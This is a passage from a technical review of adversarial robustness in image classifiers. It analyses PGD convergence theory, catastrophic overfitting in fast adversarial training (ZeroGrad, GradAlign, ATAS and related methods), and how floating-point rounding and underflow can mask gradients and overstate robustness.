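The theorem requires the number of hidden units to be at least of order d^(5/2), the budget ε to be below a limit of order (ln m)⁻², and the step size η to be below both ε² and a limit of order (ln m)⁻². With high probability over the random weights, PGD then needs at most O(η⁻²) steps to reach a point on the surface of the ball that is within O(√η) of a local maximum of the loss. If the step size shrinks suitably after that, PGD converges to the maximum itself.

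The theorem leaves its constants unspecified, so it doesn't give practical step counts. If they were all 1, the theorem would require about 17 million hidden units, a budget below 0.0036 and a step size below 0.000013 for a 784-pixel MNIST image. The upper bound would then be about six billion steps, though the actual search could be far quicker. The bound is useful because it shows that the number of steps is polynomial.

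The theorem concerns a local maximum, which may not be the worst perturbation in the ball and may not change the network's prediction.

### Where the guarantee lapses

For squared loss, Deng and colleagues' assumption about the loss derivative means that the residual |y − f| is at least r_min > 0 throughout the ball. Their proof also uses a positive lower bound B on the length of ∇f, which they derive from the random weights.

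Inside the ball, a small step of gradient ascent raises the loss by about η times the squared length of the input gradient. Substituting the two lower bounds gives

$$\eta\,\|\nabla_\delta L\|^2 = 4\eta\,(y-f)^2\,\|\nabla f\|^2 \;\ge\; 4\eta\,r_{\min}^2B^2$$

With r_min fixed, the guaranteed progress per step is proportional to η. If r_min becomes ten times smaller, that progress becomes a hundred times smaller.

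On the surface of the ball, the projection cancels the outward part of a step, so only the part of the gradient along the surface helps. The lower bound on that part is proportional to r_min B and falls to zero when the gradient points straight inward or outward. At points where the part along the surface is at least √η long, each step raises the loss by at least order η². The loss is bounded within the ball, so the search can take at most O(η⁻²) such steps before it gets near a local maximum.

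The proof must also keep the search away from the perturbations with the lowest loss on the surface, where the gradient points straight inward and a raw step makes no progress along the surface. The condition for this includes

$$\eta\;\le\;\tfrac12\,(r_{\min}B)^2$$

even if the gradient of f has the same direction everywhere. Once this condition is the strictest limit on η, a tenfold smaller r_min forces a hundredfold smaller step size and makes η⁻² ten thousand times larger. The notation O(η⁻²) hides this dependence because it treats r_min as a constant. The argument that excludes saddle points, where the search could also stall, requires a budget that shrinks in proportion to r_min.

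If a network fits a clean image exactly, the residual at the centre of the ball is zero, so no positive r_min exists. The theorem then doesn't apply to that image, even if the loss is large elsewhere in the ball.

The search may still be fast after the guarantee ends. For squared loss with constant J, a tenfold smaller residual adds only 1.15/J² to the search time by the earlier formula, while the step bound from the proof can increase ten-thousandfold. The proof uses the smallest gradient in the ball for every step, but the real gradient grows as soon as the search moves away from the target. So the slowdown that Deng and colleagues expect is mild for the loss in their theorem, unless J also shrinks.

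The assumption is much stronger when the result is extended to cross-entropy. The extension covers any loss whose derivative with respect to the output has an absolute value between two positive constants and whose second derivative is bounded. For cross-entropy with one output, the derivative is the predicted probability minus the label (0 or 1). At a margin of 10, its absolute value is 0.000045, so the lower constant can be no larger than that.

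*Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* (Mianjy and Arora, 2023) proves a guarantee for raw-gradient PGD that requires no lower limit on the residual, but its attack maximizes −ln(1 + exp(z)), where z is the margin, instead of the usual loss, ln(1 + exp(−z)). Both functions rise as the margin falls. The derivative of the replacement loss is close to 1 in absolute value at large margins and shrinks only after the attack has succeeded. With constant J, the search time under the replacement loss is (z + 1 − exp(−z))/J². At a margin of 10 with J = 1, this is about 11, compared with 22,000 for the usual loss.

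Their theorem holds for two-layer networks with leaky ReLU units, which scale negative values down instead of setting them to zero. It allows any width and any bounded starting weights. If some perturbation fools the network by a large enough margin, the attack comes within a chosen tolerance of it in a number of steps inversely proportional to that tolerance.

Training can still lengthen the search under this guarantee, because the largest allowed step size is inversely proportional to the squared norm of the hidden weights. The required number of attack steps therefore rises as the weights grow. In Mianjy and Arora's worst-case bound, the squared norm grows at most linearly with the number of weight updates, so the number of attack steps does too. This growth is far slower than the exponential of the margin.

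### The training experiment

Deng and colleagues also compared the search before adversarial training, after 10 epochs and after 100 epochs. They trained a convolutional network to distinguish odd from even digits, using 100 MNIST images of each kind at an input scale of 0.1.

The test started from deliberately poor perturbations. From a random point in the ball, 1,000 PGD steps first lowered the adversarial loss to reach a perturbation that was close to the least harmful one nearby. Another 1,000 steps then raised the loss from there. The step size was 1.0 in both stages. (Deng and colleagues flip the sign of the loss, so they describe the second stage as a path from a local maximum to a local minimum.)

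Escaping the poor starting point was still easy after 10 epochs but much harder after 100. Deng and colleagues add that the effect was stronger at larger input scales. The timing fits the late slowdown they expected. But they judge difficulty by how fast the loss rises along the path and don't report the gradient's length, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause of the difficulty.

A more complicated loss surface could produce the same curves, and Deng and colleagues themselves expect the surface to become very complicated late in training. A simple model shows why search time alone can't separate the two causes. Suppose the input gradient has a constant direction and a constant length G, and the perturbation starts on the surface of the ball at a small angle φ from the worst possible starting point. The time to travel a quarter of the way around the ball is

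$$\frac{\varepsilon}{G}\,\ln\frac{1}{\tan(\varphi/2)}$$

Escape takes longer when G is smaller or the search starts closer to the worst point. It takes 5.3ε/G from a start 0.01 radians away from that point, and 7.6ε/G from 0.001 radians away. On a real network, other local maxima, plateaus and changes in the gradient's direction could also slow the search. Repeating the 1,000 steps from the same points with the gradient rescaled to a fixed length would help separate these causes. If the search then escaped easily, the small gradient would be the likely cause.

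The choice of starting points probably exaggerates the difficulty. The first 1,000 steps are spent finding a point where the loss is low, and in a trained network the loss derivative is usually smallest there. Ordinary adversarial training starts from random perturbations, which are rarely so close to the worst starting point in a space with hundreds of dimensions.

Deng and colleagues mention another possible difficulty late in training, which is that the perturbation and the weights can cycle instead of settling when first-order methods update both. For example, suppose the loss is θδ, where θ is a single weight and δ is a single perturbation. Training moves θ to lower the loss, the attack moves δ to raise it, and both stop moving only when θ = δ = 0. If both take steps of size η at the same time, each step multiplies the distance of (θ, δ) from that point by √(1 + η²), so they spiral outward.

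Standard adversarial training restarts the perturbation for each batch, so it wouldn't follow this exact path. Its weights could still alternate between resisting one perturbation and another. The gradients in such a cycle don't have to be small, so speeding up the search wouldn't necessarily stop the cycle. Deng and colleagues leave the problem to future work.

### Smaller inputs as a remedy

Deng and colleagues propose scaling the inputs down to make the search easier. They keep the ratio of the budget ε to the average input size fixed, so smaller inputs come with a smaller ε. At random initialization the weights don't depend on the inputs, so the gradient of f can change direction less within the smaller ε-ball.

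They prove that below some threshold for ε, the loss has, with high probability, only one local maximum on the surface of the ball. That maximum is also the global one. Combined with their convergence theorem, this means that PGD finds approximately the worst perturbation in the ball when the weights are random.

Their simulations used a network with 16 hidden units and two-dimensional inputs at scales of 0.01, 1 and 100, with budgets of 0.1, 1 and 10 times the input scale. They started PGD at the lowest-loss point among 10,000 random perturbations and ran ten steps, using the best of ten step sizes between 0.000001 and 1,000. At the smallest scale, the loss surface had one maximum and the search escaped in a few steps, even when the budget was ten times the input scale. At larger scales, the surface could have many local maxima, and escape took much longer unless the budget was relatively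 small. In further simulations, wider networks generally had more regular surfaces.

The MNIST test used input scales of 0.1, 10 and 1,000 and five ratios of budget to input scale. PGD escaped easily at a scale of 0.1 with a ratio of 10, but escape was difficult at a scale of 1,000 even with a ratio of 0.001.

The MNIST test used a step size of 1.0 at every scale, which complicates the comparison. At the same ratio, the ball is 10,000 times smaller at scale 0.1 than at scale 1,000, so a step of a given length covers a fraction of it 10,000 times larger. This alone could make escape easier, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the results still differed when the nominal budget was the same (a ratio of 10 at scale 0.1 and a ratio of 0.001 at scale 1,000). Larger inputs also tend to produce larger outputs. If the loss was cross-entropy, the large-scale network could have had very large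 margins at the poor starting points, and its input gradient could have vanished before any training.

The evidence that smaller inputs help late in training is weaker. Deng and colleagues claim the benefit for the initial phase, and their proof requires weights that are independent of the inputs, but training makes the weights depend on them. Their training experiment used a small input scale of 0.1, but escape still became much harder by epoch 100.

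Training can also undo the change of scale. If the inputs are one tenth the size, a network can compute the same function with first-layer weights ten times larger. J is then ten times larger and the search takes a hundredth of the time, as if the step size were a hundred times larger on the original inputs. The speedup is the same for every image, whatever its margin. With cross-entropy, about 4.6 additional units of margin cancel this speedup.

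## Attack steps that ignore the size of the gradient

The standard attacks fix the length of each step in advance, so a small gradient doesn't shorten it. Write g for the input gradient at the current perturbation. With an ℓ∞ budget, the usual step keeps only the sign of each entry:

$$\delta_{t+1}=\mathrm{Proj}\big[\delta_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g)\big]$$

With an ℓ2 budget, the step divides the gradient by its length:

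$$\delta_{t+1}=\mathrm{Proj}\Big[\delta_t+\alpha\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}\Big]$$

The step size α now sets the distance moved. Before projection, a sign step changes every pixel with a non-zero gradient by α, and a normalized step has Euclidean length α. Multiplying the gradient g by a constant c > 0 changes neither step, because sign(cg) = sign(g) and cg/‖cg‖₂ = g/‖g‖₂.

### Steps to the boundary

In the earlier example of a two-class network whose margin has a constant gradient of length J, the input gradient points the same way everywhere, and only its length depends on the margin. Each normalized step lowers the margin by αJ, so a search that starts at margin z needs about z/(αJ) steps to reach the decision boundary. Sign steps follow the same rule, with the ℓ1 norm of the margin's gradient in place of J.

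The table uses J = 1 and chooses both step sizes so that a margin of 2 takes ten steps.

| Starting margin | Raw gradient steps (η = 0.84) | Normalized steps (α = 0.2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | about 180 | 25 |
| 10 | about 26,000 | 50 |

The remaining growth in the number of steps comes only from the distance to the decision boundary. If the network only multiplies its logits, the margin and J grow by the same factor, so the number of steps stays the same.

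A common ℓ∞ attack uses a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255. Each pixel's allowed range is then 16/255 wide, so at most eight steps in a constant direction will cross it. A ten-step attack therefore finds the worst perturbation for a linear two-class model from any starting point, whether the loss there is 0.1 or 10⁻⁹.

So the slowdown that Deng and colleagues predict for raw gradient steps doesn't carry over directly to standard PGD training, which uses sign steps.

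With three or more classes, rising confidence can change the gradient's direction as well as shrink it. In the earlier cat example, "dog" has 2.7 times the weight of "horse" in the input gradient on the clean image, and 20 times much later in training. The attack step follows the new direction but keeps the same length.

### Full length in an unreliable direction

A step proportional to a tiny gradient hardly moves the input, so it does little harm if the direction is wrong. But a step that ignores the gradient's size moves the input the full distance, even if the gradient is mostly rounding error.

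A full-length step can even lower the loss it should raise. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports such "abnormal adversarial examples" in single-step adversarial training. A few appear before catastrophic overfitting, when the network is still only slightly distorted.

Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, give a condition for full-length ℓ2 steps to settle on one perturbation. If H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input, and g is the gradient at the clean image, repeated steps of length ε from the clean image converge when

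$$\frac{2\varepsilon\,\|H\|}{\|g\|_2}<1$$

For squared loss with constant J and residual r, this condition becomes r/J > 2ε. The ratio r/J is the distance from the image to a point where the output equals its target, so the condition fails once the network fits the image closely. The gradient points in opposite directions on the two sides of the target, so a tiny change in the output can reverse a full-length step. Under two-class cross-entropy with constant J, the left side of the original condition stays below 2εJ no matter how small the loss gets, so a vanishing loss doesn't by itself make the gradient's direction unreliable.

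### Constants in the denominator

Implementations often add a small constant c to the denominator of the normalized step to avoid dividing by zero. The step's length is then

$$\alpha\,\frac{\|g\|_2}{\|g\|_2+c}$$

With c = 10⁻¹⁰ and a gradient of length 10⁻¹², the step is about 1% of its intended length. When the gradient is much smaller than c, the update is in effect a raw gradient step with step size α/c, and the exponential slowdown returns.

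The constant slows the search only when margins are large. For cross-entropy with J = 1, the gradient has length 10⁻¹² at a margin of 27.6, and a search starting there takes about 4.6 times as many steps as it would without the constant. A search starting at a margin of 32 takes about 250 times as many.

The effect of a small constant depends on where it is added. In their ImageNet experiments, Mehouachi and Jabari add 10⁻¹² to the absolute value of every gradient entry, then normalize and restore the signs. If all the absolute values are far below 10⁻¹², the adjusted values are nearly equal, so the step keeps its full length and becomes a sign step.

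### Small entries and the ZeroGrad argument

Sign steps give near-zero gradient entries the same weight as large ones. Suppose one pixel's gradient entry is a millionth the size of another's. A normalized ℓ2 step moves the first pixel a millionth as far as the second, but a sign step moves both by the same amount. If a weight update changes the small entry from slightly positive to slightly negative, FGSM with a budget of 8/255 changes that pixel's perturbation from +8/255 to −8/255.

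Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues (2021), in *ZeroGrad*, propose that such flips cause catastrophic overfitting. They start from the loss on an FGSM example, where the perturbation δ itself depends on the weights θ. The full derivative with respect to the weights has two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\;+\;\Big(\frac{\partial \delta}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{T}\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$$

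The two terms must cancel at a minimum of the loss. The second term contains the derivative of the sign function, which is infinite at zero. Golgooni and colleagues assume that some entry of the input gradient is zero at the clean image but not at the perturbed image, and that it changes when the weights change. The second term is then infinite, so they conclude that the first term, which is the weight update, must become huge near a minimum. They expect this late in training because adversarially robust networks have sparser input gradients, with more entries close to zero.

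The argument is a heuristic. Training holds the perturbation constant while updating the weights, so it never computes the second term. If the second term is infinite, the objective jumps at those weights, but the first term can stay moderate.

These entries are also small in a different sense from the gradients that Deng and colleagues expect, because they are small compared with other entries of the same gradient. In a two-class network, greater confidence multiplies every entry by the same positive factor, so it can't flip any sign.

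### The thresholding rule and its results

ZeroGrad sets the smallest entries of the input gradient to zero before taking the sign. For each image, it draws a random starting perturbation, computes the gradient there and finds the threshold below which a fraction q of the absolute values lie. Pixels whose absolute gradient is below the threshold keep their starting perturbation. The others move by 2ε and the projection clips them, so their perturbation always ends at +ε or −ε. Because the threshold is a quantile, multiplying the whole gradient by a constant doesn't change which entries are set to zero.

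To first order, removing small gradient entries weakens the attack only slightly. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so q = 0.35 removes about 1,075 gradient entries. If t is the threshold, removing them reduces the linear estimate of the attack's gain by at most 1,075εt.

A variant called MultiGrad computes gradients at several random starts, usually three, and zeroes the entries whose signs disagree.

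Golgooni and colleagues trained a PreAct ResNet-18, a small residual network, and measured its accuracy against 50-step PGD with ten restarts at ε = 8/255. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over two training runs. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. GradAlign is a competing method that penalizes changes in the gradient's direction within the perturbation budget. The last column gives the training time for 30 epochs on CIFAR-10 with half-precision arithmetic.

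| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM with random start | 45.10 | 23.78 | 38.73 | 22.5 |
| ZeroGrad | 47.55 | 25.08 | 39.42 | 22.6 |
| MultiGrad | 47.85 | 25.31 | 43.66 | 43.9 |
| GradAlign | 47.58 | 24.52 | 42.08 | 87.9 |
| Ten-step PGD | 50.04 | 26.79 | 52.08 | 124.2 |

The random-start FGSM figures use the step size that suited each dataset. With the larger step of 1.25ε that worked on CIFAR-10, training on CIFAR-100 collapsed to 0% robust accuracy. ZeroGrad's advantage is smaller against AutoAttack, where its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 43.48%, compared with 43.21% for random-start FGSM.

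If q is too low, it does not prevent the collapse, but raising it can reduce robustness. On CIFAR-10, accuracy against PGD fell from 48.00% at q = 0.3 to 45.98% at q = 0.5. Training for 100 epochs or more required a larger q than training for 52. SVHN required q = 0.7, which Golgooni and colleagues attribute to the dataset's large areas of irrelevant background.

The weights changed far more during the epoch of the collapse than during other epochs, and FGSM perturbations for the same batch jumped at the same time. Zeroing the smallest 35% of entries removed this jump. These measurements offer some support for the mechanism, but the changes coincided with the collapse, so they could be its effects rather than its causes.

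A comparison with ten-step PGD on an FGSM-trained network gives better evidence that small entries are fragile. One epoch before the collapse, the FGSM and PGD perturbations had opposite signs on 17.6% of entries. Removing the smallest 40% of entries reduced this to 6.5%, so those entries accounted for about 63% of the disagreements. After the collapse, the signs differed on 48.5% of entries, close to the 50% expected by chance. Removing the smallest 40% reduced this to 28.7%, so the disagreements were spread almost evenly over large and small entries.

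If huge weight updates cause the collapse, limiting their size should prevent it. Golgooni and colleagues tried this by clipping the weight gradients during random-start FGSM training, with three runs per setting. With a limit of 0.06, accuracy against PGD was stable at 45.5%, but clean accuracy fell to 69%. With a limit of 0.10, clean accuracy stayed at 78%, but some runs still collapsed, so robust accuracy averaged 31% with a standard deviation of 22 points.

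### Gradient alignment

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, attribute the collapse to a loss surface that stops being locally linear. FGSM finds the exact worst perturbation if the input gradient is constant throughout the budget. They measure how nearly this holds by gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at an image x and the gradient at a random point x + η within the budget:

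$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos\big(\nabla_xL(x),\,\nabla_xL(x+\eta)\big)\big]$$

In FGSM training on CIFAR-10, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within the epoch of the collapse. Accuracy against PGD fell from 40.1% to 0%, and accuracy against FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also produced the collapse in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters, where it came from excessive sensitivity to noise. One filter's weights had grown large, and it had become an edge detector that strongly amplified small random noise. Setting that filter to zero raised alignment from 0.08 back to 0.71.

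GradAlign adds one minus the alignment to the training loss. This penalty depends only on the gradients' directions, so a network can't reduce it by shrinking them. GradAlign prevented collapse at every CIFAR-10 budget tested up to 16/255, and in further tests at 24/255 and 32/255, but training took about three times as long as with FGSM.

The two explanations overlap. ZeroGrad's argument depends on gradient entries that are zero at the clean image but nonzero at the perturbed one, which cannot exist if the gradient is constant within the perturbation budget. Golgooni and colleagues acknowledge that GradAlign implicitly discourages such entries.

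ZeroGrad falls behind GradAlign at larger budgets. At ε = 16/255 on CIFAR-10, ZeroGrad reached 19.3% accuracy against PGD, even with a smaller step and q = 0.6, while GradAlign reached 28.9%. Golgooni and colleagues doubt the value of this test because changes that large can alter an image's true class. Still, a two-step version of ZeroGrad reached about 28%, which suggests that one step was not enough to follow the curved loss, whether or not the small gradient entries were kept.

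A simpler reading of ZeroGrad is that it avoids collapse by shortening the perturbation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that random starts help FGSM mainly in this way. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 in a budget of 8/255 kept 45.35% accuracy, almost the same as random-start FGSM at 45.60%, whereas the full step gave 36.35%. (All three used early stopping.)

Golgooni and colleagues reply that random-start FGSM did not match ZeroGrad's accuracy at any step size. With q = 0.35, ZeroGrad's root-mean-square change per pixel is about 7.0/255, and random-start FGSM with a step of 1.25ε gives about 7.1/255. On CIFAR-10, neither collapsed in 30 epochs, and ZeroGrad's accuracy against PGD was more than two points higher. Perturbation size alone could therefore explain why ZeroGrad avoided collapse there, but not why it was more accurate.

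### Step sizes set from the gradient

Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, found that images with large input gradients trigger the collapse. They ranked CIFAR-10 training images by average gradient length over 30 epochs, then trained new networks on different subsets. As they raised the step size, training collapsed first on the subsets with large gradients. When they trained on all images, the loss surface became distorted first around the tenth with the largest gradients.

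Their method, ATAS, gives such images shorter steps. It keeps a moving average v of each image's squared gradient length and takes a sign step of size

$$\alpha=\frac{\gamma}{c+\sqrt v}$$

For CIFAR-10, c is 0.01 and γ/c is 16/255. An image whose average gradient length is 0.01 gets a step of 8/255, and one with a length of 0.03 gets 4/255. The constant c keeps the step from exceeding 16/255, which it approaches as the gradient vanishes. A step of that size can move any pixel across the whole range allowed by a budget of 8/255.

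ATAS starts each search from the perturbation of the previous epoch. Against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained with ATAS classified 45.38% of images correctly, compared with 42.51% for a fixed-step method with the same starting rule. Ten-step PGD training reached 45.97% but took 1.23 hours, compared with 0.30 for ATAS. Huang and colleagues also prove a faster convergence bound for a related method, but they assume that the loss is concave in the input, and cross-entropy is convex in the input even for a linear classifier.

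*Adapting Step-size* (2023) instead scales each attack step by the gradients accumulated during the search, which replaces the sign function.

The 2026 method SORA, by Teymourian and colleagues, sets the step size from the loss surface's curvature. They observed that a collapsed network can resist FGSM at the step length used in training and fail at shorter ones. SORA therefore draws a random step size for every pixel, up to a limit α*. It computes this limit from the ratio

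$$\frac{p^{T}g'}{\|g\|_1}$$

where g is the gradient at the start of the step, p is its sign and g′ is the gradient at the end. The ratio compares the slope of the loss along the step at its two ends. If v is now the running average of this ratio, α* is proportional to 1/(1 − v), with a cap, so steps shorten when the slope falls. Multiplying both gradients by the same constant leaves the ratio unchanged. SORA can therefore keep its step length when gradients shrink uniformly.

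### Concentrated gradients and drifting weights

Mehouachi and Jabari keep the idea that small entries matter but attribute the collapse to concentration, meaning that a few entries hold most of the gradient. For d input values, the cosine between a normalized ℓ2 step and a sign step is

$$\frac{\|g\|_1}{\sqrt d\,\|g\|_2}$$

If 1% of the gradient's entries are equally large and the rest are negligible, the cosine between the sign step and the gradient is 0.1, so the two are almost perpendicular. In the CIFAR-10 runs, the gradient became sharply more concentrated in a few entries at the collapse. Its overall length also grew rather than vanishing.

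They propose steps between the two extremes. For a norm p between 2 and infinity, each gradient entry gᵢ gets a share of the step proportional to |gᵢ|^(1/(p−1)). An entry a thousand times smaller than the largest then gets 0.1% of the largest entry's share at p = 2, 10% at p = 4 and 80% at p = 32. They compare this damping of small entries with ZeroGrad's threshold.

Fixed values of p worked poorly on CIFAR-10. Values of 32 or more eventually caused collapse, and values of 2 or 4 left only 20% to 40% accuracy against PGD. Choosing p for each image from its gradient's concentration avoided collapse in all the reported tests, including 200-epoch runs. On ImageNet with a budget of 6/255, this method kept 19.79% accuracy, compared with 0.08% for FGSM. But lowering p also shortens the perturbation. At p = 32 on CIFAR-10, the perturbation's ℓ2 length is at most 78% of a sign step's, so these results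 don't fully separate the effect of concentration from that of length.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) challenges the idea of a single huge weight update. Pan trained a ResNet-18 with FGSM and saved the weights every 100 batches, together with their running average. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Moving the weights in a straight line from the running average to the collapsed network changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness. Pan concludes that the weights drift in directions that barely change the training loss, so training doesn't reverse the drift.

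Golgooni and colleagues measured weight changes over whole epochs of about 390 batches, so their measurements can't distinguish one huge update from many smaller ones. Pan measured every 50 batches and found that the cosine between the training attack and a PGD attack fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before robustness collapsed. This gradual decline fits drift better than a sudden jump.

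Pan also suggests that saturated logits create flat regions where short attacks stall. After the collapse, accuracy against three PGD steps of 2/255 rose to 86%, although attacks with ten steps still succeeded. If these attacks use sign steps, as ℓ∞ PGD normally does, a small gradient alone can't slow them. Three such steps move a pixel by at most 6/255, and the fall in the cosine means the gradient's direction had also changed.

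The order in which images lose robustness is another reason to doubt that vanishing gradients trigger the collapse. In Pan's runs, images with the smallest clean margins tended to fail first, but confidence shrinks the input gradient most on images with large margins.

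## When finite precision erases or distorts the gradient

Sign steps and normalized steps keep their length when the gradient is tiny, but not when it is exactly zero. Confidence alone never makes the cross-entropy gradient zero in exact arithmetic, but it can on a computer, because computers store only a limited number of digits.

### Rounding and underflow

Computers usually store fractions in floating-point form, which is scientific notation in base 2. Each number has a sign, a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. The 32-bit format, which is standard for neural networks, keeps 24 binary digits (about seven decimal digits). Its smallest positive number is 2⁻¹⁴⁹, or about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵.

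If a result has too many digits, the computer rounds it to the nearest number it can store. Just above 1, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.00000012 apart, so adding 0.00000001 to 1 gives exactly 1. The same happens when 10⁻³⁰ is added to 1, even though 10⁻³⁰ can be stored at full precision by itself. Underflow happens when a result is so close to zero that it is rounded to zero, as when 10⁻³⁰ is multiplied by 10⁻³⁰.

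### A two-class example

For a true class y and one other class o, the input gradient is

$$\nabla_x L=(p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+p_o\,\nabla_x z_o$$

The two coefficients have equal size and opposite signs, because the probabilities add up to 1. For an image with margin m, a common implementation computes p_y as 1/(1 + exp(−m)) and p_o as exp(−m)/(1 + exp(−m)). The table shows the results in 32-bit arithmetic.

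| Margin | Exact size of both coefficients | Computed p_y − 1 | Computed p_o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | −4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 16.5 | 6.8 × 10⁻⁸ | −1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 17 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 50 | 1.9 × 10⁻²² | 0 | 1.9 × 10⁻²² |
| 105 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴⁶ | 0 | 0 |

1 + exp(−m) rounds to 1 when the margin m exceeds about 17, so the true class's probability is exactly 1 and its coefficient is 0. The other class's coefficient stays nonzero until exp(−m) underflows, at a margin of about 103.

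Between these two margins, the computed gradient omits the true class's logit, so even its sign can be wrong. Suppose brightening a pixel raises the true class's logit at a rate of 3 and the other class's at a rate of 1. Brightening the pixel raises the margin, so the attack should darken it. The exact gradient entry is −2p_o, but the computed entry is +p_o, so a sign step brightens the pixel by the full step size.

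An attack can still make progress with this distorted gradient. If the entries of the two logit gradients are independent and follow the same normal distribution with mean zero, a sign step moves a quarter of the pixels the wrong way and lowers the margin by 71% of what it would with the undistorted gradient. If corresponding entries instead have a correlation of 0.8, the step moves about 40% of the pixels the wrong way and achieves only 32% of the undistorted reduction.

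Above a margin of about 103, the whole gradient is zero, so sign steps don't change the input, and taking more or larger steps doesn't help. A random start helps only if it lowers the margin below that threshold.

Raw gradient steps can stop changing the image much earlier, because rounding can erase a tiny step when the code adds it to a pixel. A 32-bit pixel value between 0.5 and 1 stays the same if the step is smaller than about 3 × 10⁻⁸. With a step size of 0.84 and a margin gradient of length 1 spread evenly over 784 pixels, steps become this small at a margin of about 14. Code that stores the perturbation separately can accumulate smaller steps.

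In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trace failed cross-entropy attacks to both rounding and underflow. They bound the relative error by dividing a fixed rounding error, 2⁻²³ for 32-bit numbers, by the size of the gradient term for the two largest logits. With J = 1, this bound is 0.26% at a margin of 10 and 39% at a margin of 15. Assuming a fixed rounding error overstates the error in the other class's coefficient, which stays accurate at much larger margins.

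### Thresholds in other formats

The thresholds depend on the number format. The table includes bfloat16, which has fewer significant digits than the standard 16-bit format but a much wider exponent range.

| Format | Binary digits | Margin at which p_y rounds to 1 | Margin at which exp(−m) underflows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard 16-bit | 11 | 7.6 | 17 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 5.5 | 92 |
| 32-bit | 24 | 17 | 103 |
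| 64-bit | 53 | 37 | 744 |

Some hardware replaces the very smallest numbers with zero, which lowers the 32-bit underflow threshold to 87. Software that computes 1 − p_y by adding the other classes' probabilities avoids the rounding problem, so both coefficients stay nonzero until they underflow. Individual gradient entries can underflow earlier, because backpropagation multiplies the coefficients by other small numbers.

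Plain gradient descent reaches these thresholds slowly. In the linear classifier of Soudry and colleagues, the smallest margin grows roughly like ln t, so it would pass the 32-bit rounding threshold after about 17 million updates and the underflow threshold after about 7 × 10⁴⁴. An image whose margin is twice as large passes the rounding threshold after about 4,100 updates. With a faster schedule, Lyu and Li reached a loss of 10⁻⁸⁰⁰, which corresponds to a margin of about 1,800 and is beyond even the 64-bit range.

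### Rescaling the logits of a CIFAR-10 defence

Croce and Hein tested how much finite precision can weaken an attack on a CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and colleagues. They divided the network's logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000, which doesn't change any prediction. They ran 100 sign steps of PGD on cross-entropy with a budget of 0.031, using 1,000 test images.

With the original logits, almost every gradient entry was exactly zero on correctly classified images. PGD was ineffective and greatly overestimated the network's robustness. Dividing the logits reduced the share of zeros and gave a much more accurate estimate.

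Separate tests on the full test set show how large the overestimate was. The PGD results are for 100 steps with five random restarts.

| Attack | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 81.30 |
| PGD on cross-entropy | 78.94 |
| PGD on the difference between logits | 40.28 to 42.30 |
| FAB | 40.73 |
| AutoAttack | 40.22 |

PGD on cross-entropy gave the same 78.94% at all three step sizes tested, as expected if the gradient is zero. The range for PGD on the difference between logits is over the same three step sizes.

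FAB (Croce and Hein, 2019, *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*) is a gradient-based attack that uses the estimated distance to the decision boundary, which doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. FAB's success on this defence shows that the logits still had useful gradients where the loss did not.

Other studies found that the scale of the logits affects the measured robustness. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) reports that accuracy against PGD changed clearly when the logits were multiplied by factors from 0.001 to 1,000. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that rescaling another defence's logits before the softmax lowered its accuracy by about 11%. Rescaling also changes the relative weights of the wrong classes in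 the gradient, so an improved attack doesn't prove that finite precision was the cause.

Very small logits can also be a problem. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (2021) describes one defence whose large logits made the loss round to zero, and another whose logits were so close to zero that the softmax gave all classes similar probabilities. With such small logits, the attack pushes towards all the wrong classes instead of mainly towards the closest one.

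*Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) found that the loss can also reach zero in many conventionally trained models with no special defence. For one CIFAR-10 network trained without regularization, correcting the problem lowered accuracy by 8.71% against FGSM and 0.87% against PGD, at a budget of 4/255. With weight decay, the reductions were 4.48% and 0.19%, which fits the expectation that smaller weights keep the logits smaller.

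An attack with an unlimited budget should always reduce accuracy to zero, so any accuracy that remains can reveal such failures. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) ran this check on a small residual network. One iterative cross-entropy attack left accuracy at 16% even though it could change every pixel by the full brightness range. This indicates gradient masking, where gradients mislead or stall an attack although adversarial examples exist. The result doesn't identify rounding or underflow as the cause.

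### Super-fitting

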